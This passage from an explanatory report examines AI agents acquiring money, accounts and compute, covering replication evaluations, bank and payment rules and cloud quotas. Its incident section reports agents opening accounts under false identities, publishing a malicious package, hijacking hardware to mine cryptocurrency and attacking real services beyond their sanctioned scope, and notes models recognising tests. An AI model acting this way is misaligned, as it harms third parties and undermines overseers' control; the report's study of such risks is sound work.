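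The café's $317 pastry was something between a gift and an ordinary sale. The start-up got some advertising for its money, but that was valuable mainly because journalists were writing about Mona. The same doubt applies when someone publicly tells an agent to make money and then sells something to people following the experiment. Such sales are real income, but they depend on an audience that may lose interest within weeks, as the café's customers apparently did.

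Users of OpenClaw and similar frameworks have posted about such experiments. A post is useful evidence of earning only if it identifies who paid and what they received, and includes the cost of the model and the hours the owner put in. The LinkedIn post that Qu and colleagues cite does not meet this standard. Revenue alone would make even Andon Market look like a success, because it took in $20,000 in five months, but the shop could not pay its assistant.

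## What safety evaluations and incidents show

Andon Labs gave its shopkeeping agents their money, bank accounts and leases. Safety evaluators want to know what an agent could obtain without such a sponsor. Most of their evidence comes from tests, but since July 2026 some has come from agents that obtained accounts and computing power on the real internet without being asked.

### How evaluators test resource acquisition

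To copy itself to a new machine, an agent needs money, an account with a cloud provider and a rented server. It then has to move its files there and keep the copy running. Evaluators usually test these steps separately and supply whatever the earlier steps would have produced, so an agent that has to configure a server starts with a working cloud account. Otherwise, if the agent failed to open the account, evaluators would not learn whether it could configure the server.

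The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a set of 20 such tests called RepliBench. In one, the agent signs up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, with a simulated confirmation email and text message. In another, it has to create and deploy copies of itself. Simulation protects real companies and lets evaluators repeat a task under the same conditions, but it removes some real defences, such as a bank that declines the card or a fraud team that notices five similar applications in one morning.

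An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators repeat each task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, normally uses ten attempts per model. Ten attempts are enough to show a trend across many tasks, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any single task. An agent that succeeds in six of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

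Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that an agent can't do something. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. Few people would employ such an unreliable agent, but somebody who ran a thousand copies could expect about fifty to succeed, as long as one copy's failure didn't alert the provider to the others.

### The tests of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested three agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one based on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, once each on 12 tasks. Finding a password in a computer's files was among the easiest. Other tasks were to set up a Bitcoin wallet and to install a language model on a rented Amazon server. The hardest were to retrain a model to handle longer texts and to obtain a student's university login by phishing. The student had agreed, and the researchers intercepted the emails and wrote the replies.

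The agents often failed to sign up with email providers and similar services, so the researchers supplied working accounts for most of the tasks. In the phishing test, one GPT-4 agent needed web hosting for a fake login page. It had an email address but entered an invented one on the sign-up forms. It gave up on the first hosting company after a security check, and on the second company's site it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. It never reached the payment step. It had also researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student.

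The Claude agent had to make sure the program running it would restart after a crash. It guessed wrong about where the program was stored, then tried to test its solution with a command that would have shut the program down. The agent kept running only because the researchers had given it a stand-in for the real program.

Researchers also overrode the agents' refusals by replacing each one with a sentence that agreed to the task. They did this ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. This was reasonable in a test of ability, since someone who stole a model could train it not to refuse, but an ordinary user would have got less from the same agents.

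Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than surviving independently on the internet. The agents' failures were therefore good evidence that they could not survive this way, but passing all 12 tasks would not have shown that an agent could. The researchers also warned that the result might not last. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's additional training was meant to make it helpful and harmless rather than better at such tasks.

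In 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on what it called self-proliferation tasks and measured, in bits, how much help the agents needed from a human expert. An expert who chooses the best of eight actions proposed by a model gives three bits of help, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of eight. An agent that needs only a few bits to complete a long task can almost do it alone, so the measure can show progress before the first success. A test that records only success or failure would score that agent the same as one that made no progress. DeepMind found no strong dangerous capabilities in these models but reported early warning signs.

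### From under 5% to over 60%

AISI tracks 11 of its 20 RepliBench tasks over time, covering obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying a model onto that compute and keeping the copy there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

An agent could reach a 60% average on these tasks and still have no chance of replicating. For example, it might always succeed at seven of them but never at the other four, one of which it needs to replicate. The breakdown suggests that the models' abilities were uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

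Even if an agent were equally good at every step, the result would depend on whether it could try again. Suppose an agent has to complete four steps and has a 60% chance of success on each attempt. It would complete all four 13% of the time with one attempt per step, and 77% of the time with up to three. In a closed test environment, trying again only uses more tokens. In the real world, a provider may block the applicant after a failed sign-up, and the agent would have to start again somewhere else.

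Under real conditions, an agent would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing, and AISI considered the models of the time unlikely to manage this. AISI's RepliBench includes a simplified identity check, but passing it would be weak evidence that an agent could pass a real bank's checks.

The trend ends in summer 2025, so it leaves out more than a year of new models. A fixed compute limit can also understate a model's ability. In 2026, AISI reported that raising agents' compute limit changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. An agent could therefore fail a test because it ran out of tokens, even if it might eventually have opened an account.

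Other findings make high scores harder to trust. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. If agents also cheat on replication tests, some may pass without the skill being tested. Agents can also recognise a test. An agent that AISI ran in a closed environment in April identified the institute by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research. A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found no model that reasoned about underperforming, though a few noticed the test and behaved differently.

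In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reported no confirmed real-world case of an AI system operating outside human control as of June 2026. They judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and acquire resources independently, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. The incidents that followed within weeks support the judgement that the gap was narrowing. They are weaker evidence that systems have now fully demonstrated those abilities, because the agents obtained accounts and compute but did not use them to support themselves.

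### Accounts in false names

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI gave agents on a simulated network in July. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations.

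In the most serious case, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 obtained several accounts under false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press for malicious code to be approved. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

A GitHub account is free and requires much less proof of identity than a bank account, so the agent's success in opening GitHub accounts is weak evidence that it could have opened a bank account. The agent left instructions for reusing the GitHub accounts, and later agents found and used them. Agents that have never passed a sign-up check can therefore benefit from an account that another agent opened. Stopping the agent doesn't close the account, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left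 behind.

The report's figures allow a comparison between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Claude Mythos 5 behaves like this. Some runs influenced others through the shared accounts, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. Mistakes in some instructions also led agents to believe they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

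### A package on a public registry

Claude Mythos 5 was also involved in the incident closest to economic agency, because the agent tried to get money. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model was told it had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open. The agent obtained an email account and an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package there. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

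The agent tried and failed to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It then found a free email service that it could use instead. Payment is probably a stronger barrier to compute than it was to email, because free high-end processors are much harder to find than free mailboxes.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) retracted much of this. It reported a fourth incident and concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. The researchers reran the model from points in the original record, making it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but kept taking offensive actions until the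 evidence was unambiguous.

The later account is more convincing because it rests on experiments, not just on what the model wrote about its beliefs. However, Anthropic was still assessing its own product. It has given METR access to the records and its employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the exercises. Mythos 5 sought money for one step of its task, not to keep itself running. Anthropic was paying for every token, but the agent still exceeded the limits Anthropic had set. An agent whose task is fully funded may still look for accounts or money of its own if it meets an obstacle its sponsor did not anticipate.

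### Compute without a purchase

Researchers on a project affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had used some of their training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing calculations for the currency's network. Nobody had told it to do this, and the team discovered the mining through alerts from its cloud firewall. It is unclear whether the agent earned anything.

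Cryptocurrency mining is a direct way to turn compute into money, since it needs no client, reputation or identity check. But mining on rented AI processors generally earns less than the rent, so an agent that paid its own bills would usually lose money. Mining can look profitable only when somebody else pays for the hardware, as the research team did here.

OpenAI's agents also used computing power without buying it during their attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) relays a Reuters report that an agent compromised accounts on four services. It also took over an environment hosted by the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the wider attack. The attack ended on 13 July, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on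 21 July. OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the breach could have prompted an earlier response.

Tests that treat resource acquisition as a series of purchases miss these cases. An agent that takes over a machine doesn't need to earn money or pass a sign-up check first. But it can lose the machine as soon as the owner notices, whereas a paying customer can expect to keep access as long as the payments continue. Theft may therefore suit an agent that needs compute for a few hours better than one that has to run for months.

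### What the counts leave out

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems, Tom's Guide reports. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also acknowledged incidents. These reports show that such behaviour happens at several companies, but not how often, because OpenAI's figure counts the organisations it notified, not the runs in which nothing went wrong.

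The incidents at the four companies are also not fully independent, because Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, was involved in both the Anthropic and the Meta cases. In both, a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, so any list of incidents probably omits those at companies that haven't searched their records.

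Public reports from users have a similar problem, because people are more likely to share an alarming conversation than a dull one. Bollinger and colleagues cite an observatory that has documented hundreds of real-world incidents from conversations people shared online. These reports are still useful for learning what kinds of behaviour occur.

Rates of unauthorised or harmful actions by AI models depend heavily on what is counted. Anthropic first found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or roughly one in 23,500. It then built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

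The two figures are compatible because the first includes a great many runs in which the model probably had no reason to look beyond its exercise, while the second includes only runs designed to give it a reason. The rate for ordinary use could be lower than both, since users rarely ask an agent to carry out a cyberattack and released models have additional safeguards. The simulated exercise may also exaggerate the danger, because in the replications the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

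The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it isn't industry-wide. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests in system cards. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. But Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not reveal how serious the problem was. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave the model mixed signals about whether the environment was real and set it a task with no permitted solution. Its testing now includes such an exercise.

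No comparable test yet measures whether an agent could keep what it obtains. The package stayed on the registry for about an hour, and the unsanctioned activity on GitHub lasted a few days. An agent that funds itself from its earnings would need accounts that stay open through months of payments, complaints and provider reviews, and a test that ends when the account opens can't measure whether accounts last that long.

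## Banks, payment systems and identity checks

A bank account is harder to obtain than a mailbox or a GitHub account, and the bank keeps checking it after it opens. An agent with a sponsor can avoid most of this by using the sponsor's account. In autumn 2026, several large US banks began to block agents from using customers' accounts, or to hold customers responsible for what the agents did, while payment companies were building ways to give agents limited permission to spend.

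### What the bank asks

Suppose the bakery owner turns the bakery into a company and has the agent apply for a business account. The details vary by country, but US banks go through roughly these steps.

To identify the customer, the bank collects the company's name, address and tax number. For a person, it needs at least a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. An AI agent can type all of this into the form, but it has to use the owner's and the company's details because it has none of its own.

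**Verification.** The bank then checks that the details are genuine and belong to the applicant. It may look up the company in a public register, ask the owner to photograph a passport, and compare the passport photo with a new photo of the owner's face. The agent has no passport or face to photograph, so its only honest option is to pass the request to the owner.

**Beneficial owners.** A company can hide the people behind it, so the bank asks which individuals own at least 25%, directly or through other companies. Suppose the baker owns 60% of the bakery and a holding company owns 40%. An investor with 70% of the holding company indirectly owns 28% of the bakery (0.7 × 0.4), so the bank needs that person's details too. The bank must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, even if nobody owns 25%. Luna chooses the stock and staff at Andon Market,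 but a bank could not list Luna as that individual and would need a human from Andon Labs.

In sanctions screening, a bank compares its customers' names with official lists of people and organisations it may not serve, and uses dates of birth to rule out namesakes. An AI agent's name is useless for this, because its operator can change it at any time and thousands of other agents may share it.

To rate a company's risk, the bank asks what the company does, where its money comes from and how much it expects to pay in and out. A bakery with local customers gets a lower risk rating than a new company that sends large sums abroad. An agent with access to the accounts could answer these questions well, perhaps better than the owner. But the bank is rating the company, and it has little experience judging whether an agent makes the account riskier.

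Once the account is open, the bank monitors it with software that compares payments with what the bank expected. If something looks wrong, staff may ask questions, hold a payment, report it to the authorities or close the account. An agent that pays 200 tiny invoices at three in the morning could set off an alert without doing any harm. The bank's file also doesn't change if the sponsor replaces the agent's model with a much less careful one.

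These steps prevent an agent without a sponsor from honestly opening a bank account. They are much less effective against a sponsor who opens the account properly and then stops supervising the agent, because the sponsor answered all the bank's questions truthfully.

### The login, the limited card and the wallet

The sponsor can let the agent pay in several lawful ways, though a bank's contract may forbid the first one in the table.

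| | Customer's own login | Limited token or virtual card | Self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is known | The customer; the agent looks like the customer | The customer, and in some schemes the agent as well | Perhaps nobody, until the coins pass through an exchange |
| Limits on the agent | Whatever limits the customer has | An amount, a seller or an expiry date | The balance, unless the wallet has rules of its own |
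| Who can stop a payment | The bank or the customer | The card issuer, the network or the customer | For major stablecoins, the issuer can freeze the coins |
| Getting money back | Depends on the law and the type of error | The customer can dispute the charge | Depends on the seller's goodwill |

A virtual card is an extra card number linked to the customer's real account. If the bakery owner gives the agent a virtual card that has a $40 limit and works only at a flour mill, the agent can lose at most $40. If the agent has the owner's banking password instead, it could empty the account. The limited card is clearly better than the password for a sponsor who wants to stay in control, and it also protects the bank.

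The wallet is useful mainly to an agent that must operate without an identified customer, or that makes payments too small for cards. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a report from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group of US retail banks, warns that agents looking for the lowest price may move payments to new systems with fewer protections. Card networks use part of the fees they charge merchants to fund refunds beyond what the law requires. A cryptocurrency payment may be cheaper because it includes no such protection. The banks have an interest in this argument because they earn money from card fees, but it is still fair, since an agent told to minimise the price has no reason to value a right to a refund.

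### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced the x402 payment protocol in 2025. An AI agent could use it to buy, for example, a weather forecast that costs one cent. The name refers to the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago but websites hardly ever used.

1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server, as if it were free.
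2. The server replies with the code 402, the price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's program checks the price against its budget and signs an authorisation with the wallet's key. The signature covers the amount, the recipient, an expiry time and a one-time number, so nobody can use the authorisation twice.
4. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
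5. The server checks the signature and the wallet's balance, usually with the help of a company called a facilitator.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the server sends the forecast and a receipt.

The agent doesn't open an account with the seller, and neither needs to know who the other is. The method therefore suits tiny purchases from sellers the agent may never use again. A facilitator can refuse a payment, for instance because the wallet's address is on a sanctions list, but the seller may use a different facilitator or process the payment itself.

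### Signed mandates and the shared checkout

When a person clicks "buy", the click is evidence that they wanted the purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that an agent's purchase lacks this evidence, because the customer gave permission earlier and only for certain conditions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, replaces the click with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer approved.

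If the bakery owner is present, the seller signs an offer with the exact goods and price, and the owner signs to accept it. If the owner will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, such as permission to buy 50 kilograms of rye flour for at most $40 before Friday, and the agent has to find an offer that fits. The card network and the bank can see from a separate payment mandate that an agent was involved and whether the owner was present, so they can treat the payment as riskier if they wish.

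A signed mandate naming superseal.club would have made it easy to prove that buying superseal.cc was a mistake, but one asking for "a good address for the website" would have proved much less. Signed mandates mostly help settle disputes after a purchase. They don't stop anyone from misleading an agent into a bad purchase within its limits.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in the same month, standardises the checkout. The agent sends the shop a list of goods, and the shop returns the current price, tax and delivery options. The agent can change the order until the customer confirms it, and then passes the shop a payment token that works only there, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop decides whether to accept the order, charges the token through its own payment company and remains responsible for delivery and returns.

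The protocols can work together because they handle different parts of a purchase (a signed mandate, a checkout and a transfer of money). AP2 and the protocol from OpenAI and Stripe both start with an identified customer, while x402 works equally well without one.

### How many people use them

Chainalysis published a count of more than 138 million x402 payments, which includes even tiny or pointless ones. In March 2026, the blockchain data firm Artemis estimated the protocol's volume at about $28,000 a day, less than a busy supermarket takes in. It considered around half of the transactions artificial, such as wallets trading with themselves. Use may have grown since, but a higher transaction count alone would not show this, because artificial payments cost almost nothing to make.

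Purchases through AP2 or the shared checkout are harder to count, since most of them end as ordinary card payments. By spring 2026, OpenAI had scaled back its checkout inside ChatGPT and let merchants use their own, which suggests that early demand was weak. In a survey that PYMNTS reported in September, half of Americans had made a purchase with the help of AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. The share who have done so is probably well below 24%, since that figure measures willingness rather than use.

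### Rules for stablecoins and wallets

Companies that issue stablecoins must follow rules much like a bank's. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 allows only licensed companies with full reserves to issue payment stablecoins. Issuers must identify their customers, watch for money laundering and comply with sanctions. They must also be technically able to block or freeze coins when the law requires it. The Act takes full effect by 18 January 2027.

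The issuer's customers are the people who buy new coins from it or redeem old ones. Between purchase and redemption, a coin may pass through hundreds of wallets whose holders the issuer has never identified. The Act deliberately allows for this by exempting direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves, as well as software that helps an individual keep their own coins. An agent is not an individual, so these exemptions probably wouldn't help one without a sponsor, but the Act doesn't require such an agent's wallet to pass an identity check.

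The European Union requires authorisation for stablecoin issuers too. Exchanges there must identify both sides of a transfer, and if a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodied wallet, the exchange must verify that the customer controls the wallet. These rules work when coins pass through a regulated company. If sellers of forecasts, model access and servers accept coins directly, an agent has less need for an exchange, and fewer of its transactions are subject to the exchange's checks.

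### What the banks did in autumn 2026

According to National Law Review, the immediate trigger for the banks' measures was Meta's launch of Muse, a personal assistant that could log in to websites for its user. Some customers gave agents like this their banking passwords. The table combines National Law Review's survey of the measures with the banks' own statements and later news reports.

| Institution | Date in 2026 | What it barred or changed | What it still allows |
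|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | No outside agents inside customer accounts; from January 2027, customers answer for any agent they let in | Reading balances and similar data through providers such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents, 10 to 20 times a week | Planned connections for information, but not for moving money |
| Citi | 16 October, new terms by November | No outside agents logging in or making transactions; customers answer for agents they give access | Limited reading through certain providers |
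| Wells Fargo | Terms from 24 November | No general ban, but customers bear the risk and the bank may block particular tools | Agents, at the customer's own risk |
| PNC | November | No ban reported; PNC disclaims responsibility for outside agents | Sharing data with apps without sharing the password |

The rows for Citi and PNC draw partly on TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. PNC's data sharing goes back to an agreement that PNC (2024) announced with Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other apps.

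Wells Fargo's terms permit agents at the customer's risk, although the National Law Review's introduction lists the bank among those that refuse to let agents log in. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that it "may" treat an agent's requests as theirs. According to the National Law Review, the full terms are stricter, and every transaction by an agent counts as authorised.

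Bank of America also restricted agents. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), the bank wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and will keep the restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises.

On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts, and that some of the agents seemed to be acting beyond their instructions or had contacted call centres. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that nobody had confirmed any customer losses, and that Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it had seen no rogue ones. So the banks blocked agents mainly because of a risk they expected.

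Schwab's count looks tiny for a company with tens of millions of accounts. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, agreed that the number was small and thought customers were not using agents in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so the true number of attempts could be much higher. FDX (2026), a North American body that sets standards for sharing financial data, noted in slides for a July webinar that some banks see traffic from agents but find it hard to distinguish from human traffic.

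### Security, or deposits

The National Law Review notes that an agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own. Anyone who steals the password from the agent's provider gets the same access, and someone who plants misleading text on a website may be able to influence the agent's payments. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents. These concerns would justify refusing shared passwords even if agents never made mistakes.

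Banks also stand to lose money. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move savings from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer who moved $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. By one estimate, such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. At a gap of 3.2 percentage points, customers would have to move about $1.5 trillion to cause that loss.

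Limiting agents to reading data protects the bank against both theft and the loss of deposits to competitors, so the policy alone isn't evidence of which concern matters more. But a bank worried only about passwords could offer agents a secure connection with a low limit on transfers, and neither JPMorgan nor Schwab has announced one. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The wish to keep deposits is very probably part of the reason for the decision.

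In PYMNTS's *PNC Combats AI-Enabled Deposit Flight With Better Tech and Service* (2026), PNC accepts that technology makes deposits easier to move and argues that banks have to compete by offering customers something better.

The case for letting customers choose their own agents is fairly simple. The money is theirs, and they may already let a relative or accountant manage it. An agent can compare interest rates every week, which few people have the patience to do, and a bank's own agent is unlikely to recommend a competitor. Banks can reply that cheap deposits fund loans, so some customers might lose through more expensive mortgages what others gain on their savings. The benefits may therefore be smaller than they look, but that is not a strong reason to stop a customer from getting a better rate.

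Banks have overestimated this kind of threat before. According to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, *Business Week* asked in 2000 whether traditional banks could survive the internet. None of the new internet banks survived as independent companies, and today 77% of consumers manage their accounts mainly through banks' own websites and apps. An agent is a more serious competitor in one respect, because it can compare many banks at once and the customer might rarely see any bank's app.

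US regulators could settle part of the dispute. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an open banking rule, known as Section 1033, requiring banks to share a customer's data free of charge with third parties the customer has authorised. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court stopped enforcement, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for review in August. It still has to decide whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative, which could include the company behind an agent. Even the original rule mostly covered data, so customers could gain the right to have an agent read their balance but still have to make transfers themselves.

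### What Regulation E covers

Regulation E protects US consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of noticing the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The main exception is that customers are responsible for transfers made by anyone they gave a card, code or other means of access, until they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission. The law firm Goodwin extends this exception to AI agents and adds that the bank may also be responsible if it broke its own security procedures.

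How this applies to an agent with the customer's password depends on what went wrong:

- If the agent pays $900 towards an electricity bill of $90, the customer probably bears the loss, because they gave the agent access, even though it went too far. The electricity company may of course return the money.
- If a thief steals the password from the agent's provider and sends $900 to himself, the transfer should count as unauthorised. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat transfers made with credentials from a data breach this way.
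- If a fraudster plants text on a website that makes the agent send him $900, the answer is unclear. Nobody stole the password, and the customer did give the agent access, but the fraudster had no authority at all.
- If the customer has already told the bank to cut off the agent, later transfers should count as unauthorised. The National Law Review advises banks to be ready for such calls by recording the agent's name and resetting passwords and devices.

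The new terms are meant to settle such cases in the bank's favour. According to TechRadar, they make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent. That probably goes further than the law allows, because consumers can't sign away their rights under the statute behind Regulation E. The terms are likely to matter most where the law is unclear, as in the example of the planted text, and many customers will assume the bank is right and never complain.

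It is also unclear whether the exception covers AI agents, because it applies when the customer gives access to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human or an organisation. A bank might argue that the customer gave access to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is just the customer's tool and the customer therefore made the transfer. Either argument would usually leave the customer with the loss. But it is possible that the bank would bear the loss instead, and the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly be taking on the risk that agents get transactions wrong.

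Much the same rule already applied to customers' human representatives. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats their transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", as far as the law permits. However, a human representative gets a separate username and password, and the customer can let them view an account without letting them make payments. An agent that uses the customer's own login has no such limits. Wells Fargo therefore already has a working way to delegate access safely, and could in principle offer agents something similar.

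### Know your agent

Several companies and standards bodies want agents to identify themselves, an approach called "know your agent". The company that runs an agent registers with a certifier, such as a card network, and publishes a cryptographic key. The agent signs each request it makes to a shop or bank, which checks the signature against the published key to learn which company is responsible. The shop or bank may also learn which customer the agent works for and what that customer has allowed it to do. Visa introduced such a scheme with Cloudflare in October 2025. Meta has said it is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for someone.

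A bank that recognised an AI agent could give it a lower spending limit than its owner, record its actions separately and cut off its access without locking out the owner. This would answer most of the security objections to shared passwords.

However, a signature proves who runs an agent but doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what its user wants, since a certified agent can still misread an instruction. A dishonest operator can also leave its agent unsigned and let it pass for a human, so the scheme identifies the agents that cause least concern. Supporters can reply that registration plates don't stop dangerous driving either, but they make it possible to find the owner, and drivers without plates attract attention. For signatures to work the same way, banks must be able to spot unsigned agents, which FDX's slides suggest is still difficult. Know-your-agent schemes will therefore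 probably help honest agents gain access well before they help banks keep dishonest ones out.

Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't establish who consented to its access. In the past, a customer who connected an app to a bank account approved the scope and duration of the app's access on a screen. FDX notes that the customer may now delegate this approval to the agent, so the agent could grant itself access to data the customer never thought about. In its summary of the webinar, FDX lists agent identity, limits on what a customer delegates, and duties for the companies that operate agents among the problems that its members recognize but have not yet agreed how to solve.

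Small developers could also be at a disadvantage if a few card networks and banks decide which agents count as trustworthy, because those companies could favour their own agents or charge for certification. Several independent certifiers would reduce this risk, but shops would have to accept all of them.

### A legal entity for an AI system

A more radical proposal is to register an AI system as a legal entity, much as governments register companies. The system would have a registration number, an address for legal papers and its own money, and people could sue it. It could then identify itself to a bank in its own name.

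In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US company law might already allow software to control a company with no human members. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the European Commission did not take up the idea.

The main objection is that the people behind such an entity could use it to avoid paying for the harm it does. If an agent's entity holds $10,000 and causes $100,000 of damage, the victims lose $90,000, while the developer keeps whatever the agent has already paid the developer. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, argued that entities controlled by algorithms would be especially attractive to criminals because such entities can't be sent to prison.

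Supporters reply that limited companies create the same problem, and that lawmakers could require minimum capital, insurance and a human sponsor who remains liable. These conditions would make the proposal much safer, but they would also remove most of the difference between an AI entity and an ordinary company that uses an agent, which anyone can set up today.

Registering AI agents raises a problem that registering companies doesn't, because an agent can copy itself. If a registered agent starts a hundred copies, the law has to decide whether they are one entity or a hundred. If they count as one, they could all make the same mistake and use up the money set aside to cover it. If they count as a hundred, each copy needs its own capital and registration, which would at least slow down an agent that tried to multiply.

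Registration would not get an agent through the bank's remaining checks, because a US bank would still ask for an individual responsible for running the entity, and an agent without a sponsor has nobody to name. Lawmakers would have to change banking rules as well as company law, and investigators would then lose the human they now contact when an account looks suspicious.

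## Renting computing power

Cloud providers know much less about most of their customers than banks know about theirs, and they check customers mainly to make sure they get paid. An agent with money therefore faces fewer questions when it rents computing power than when it opens a bank account, at least if it rents only a small amount.

### Sign-up and quotas

A large cloud provider typically asks a new customer for a name, an email address, a phone number, a billing address and a payment card. It sends codes to the email address and the phone, and may place a small temporary charge on the card. The provider knows that the applicant can receive messages and has a working card, but usually relies on the bank to know who the cardholder is. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US cloud providers had no duty to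 verify customers' identities before selling them advanced AI compute.

A new account can normally rent ordinary servers immediately. The processors that run large AI models are scarcer and more expensive, so providers set a quota on how many an account may use at the same time. For the most powerful machines, a new account's quota is often zero. The customer has to request an increase, explain what the machines are for, and wait for software or an employee to decide. Approval is more likely if the account has a record of paid bills.

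Providers have good commercial reasons to set quotas. They often bill after use, so a customer with a stolen card could run up a large debt before the bank rejects the charge. Quotas also help share out scarce processors and protect honest customers from expensive mistakes. An order for thousands of processors usually goes through sales staff, and Egan and Heim suggest that providers may already run checks similar to know-your-customer (KYC) checks at that point to make sure they get paid.

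Once an account exists, the provider has little reason to check the customer's identity again. When an agent with delegated access requests a new server using the account's credentials, the provider checks that the credentials allow the request and that the account is within its quota, then starts the machine. In a company account with a quota of 64 processors, an agent could start eight of them without a new identity check. If each costs $3 an hour and nobody notices from 9 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, the company owes $1,440. A budget alert may only send an email and leave the machines running.

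### Permission to buy and permission to use

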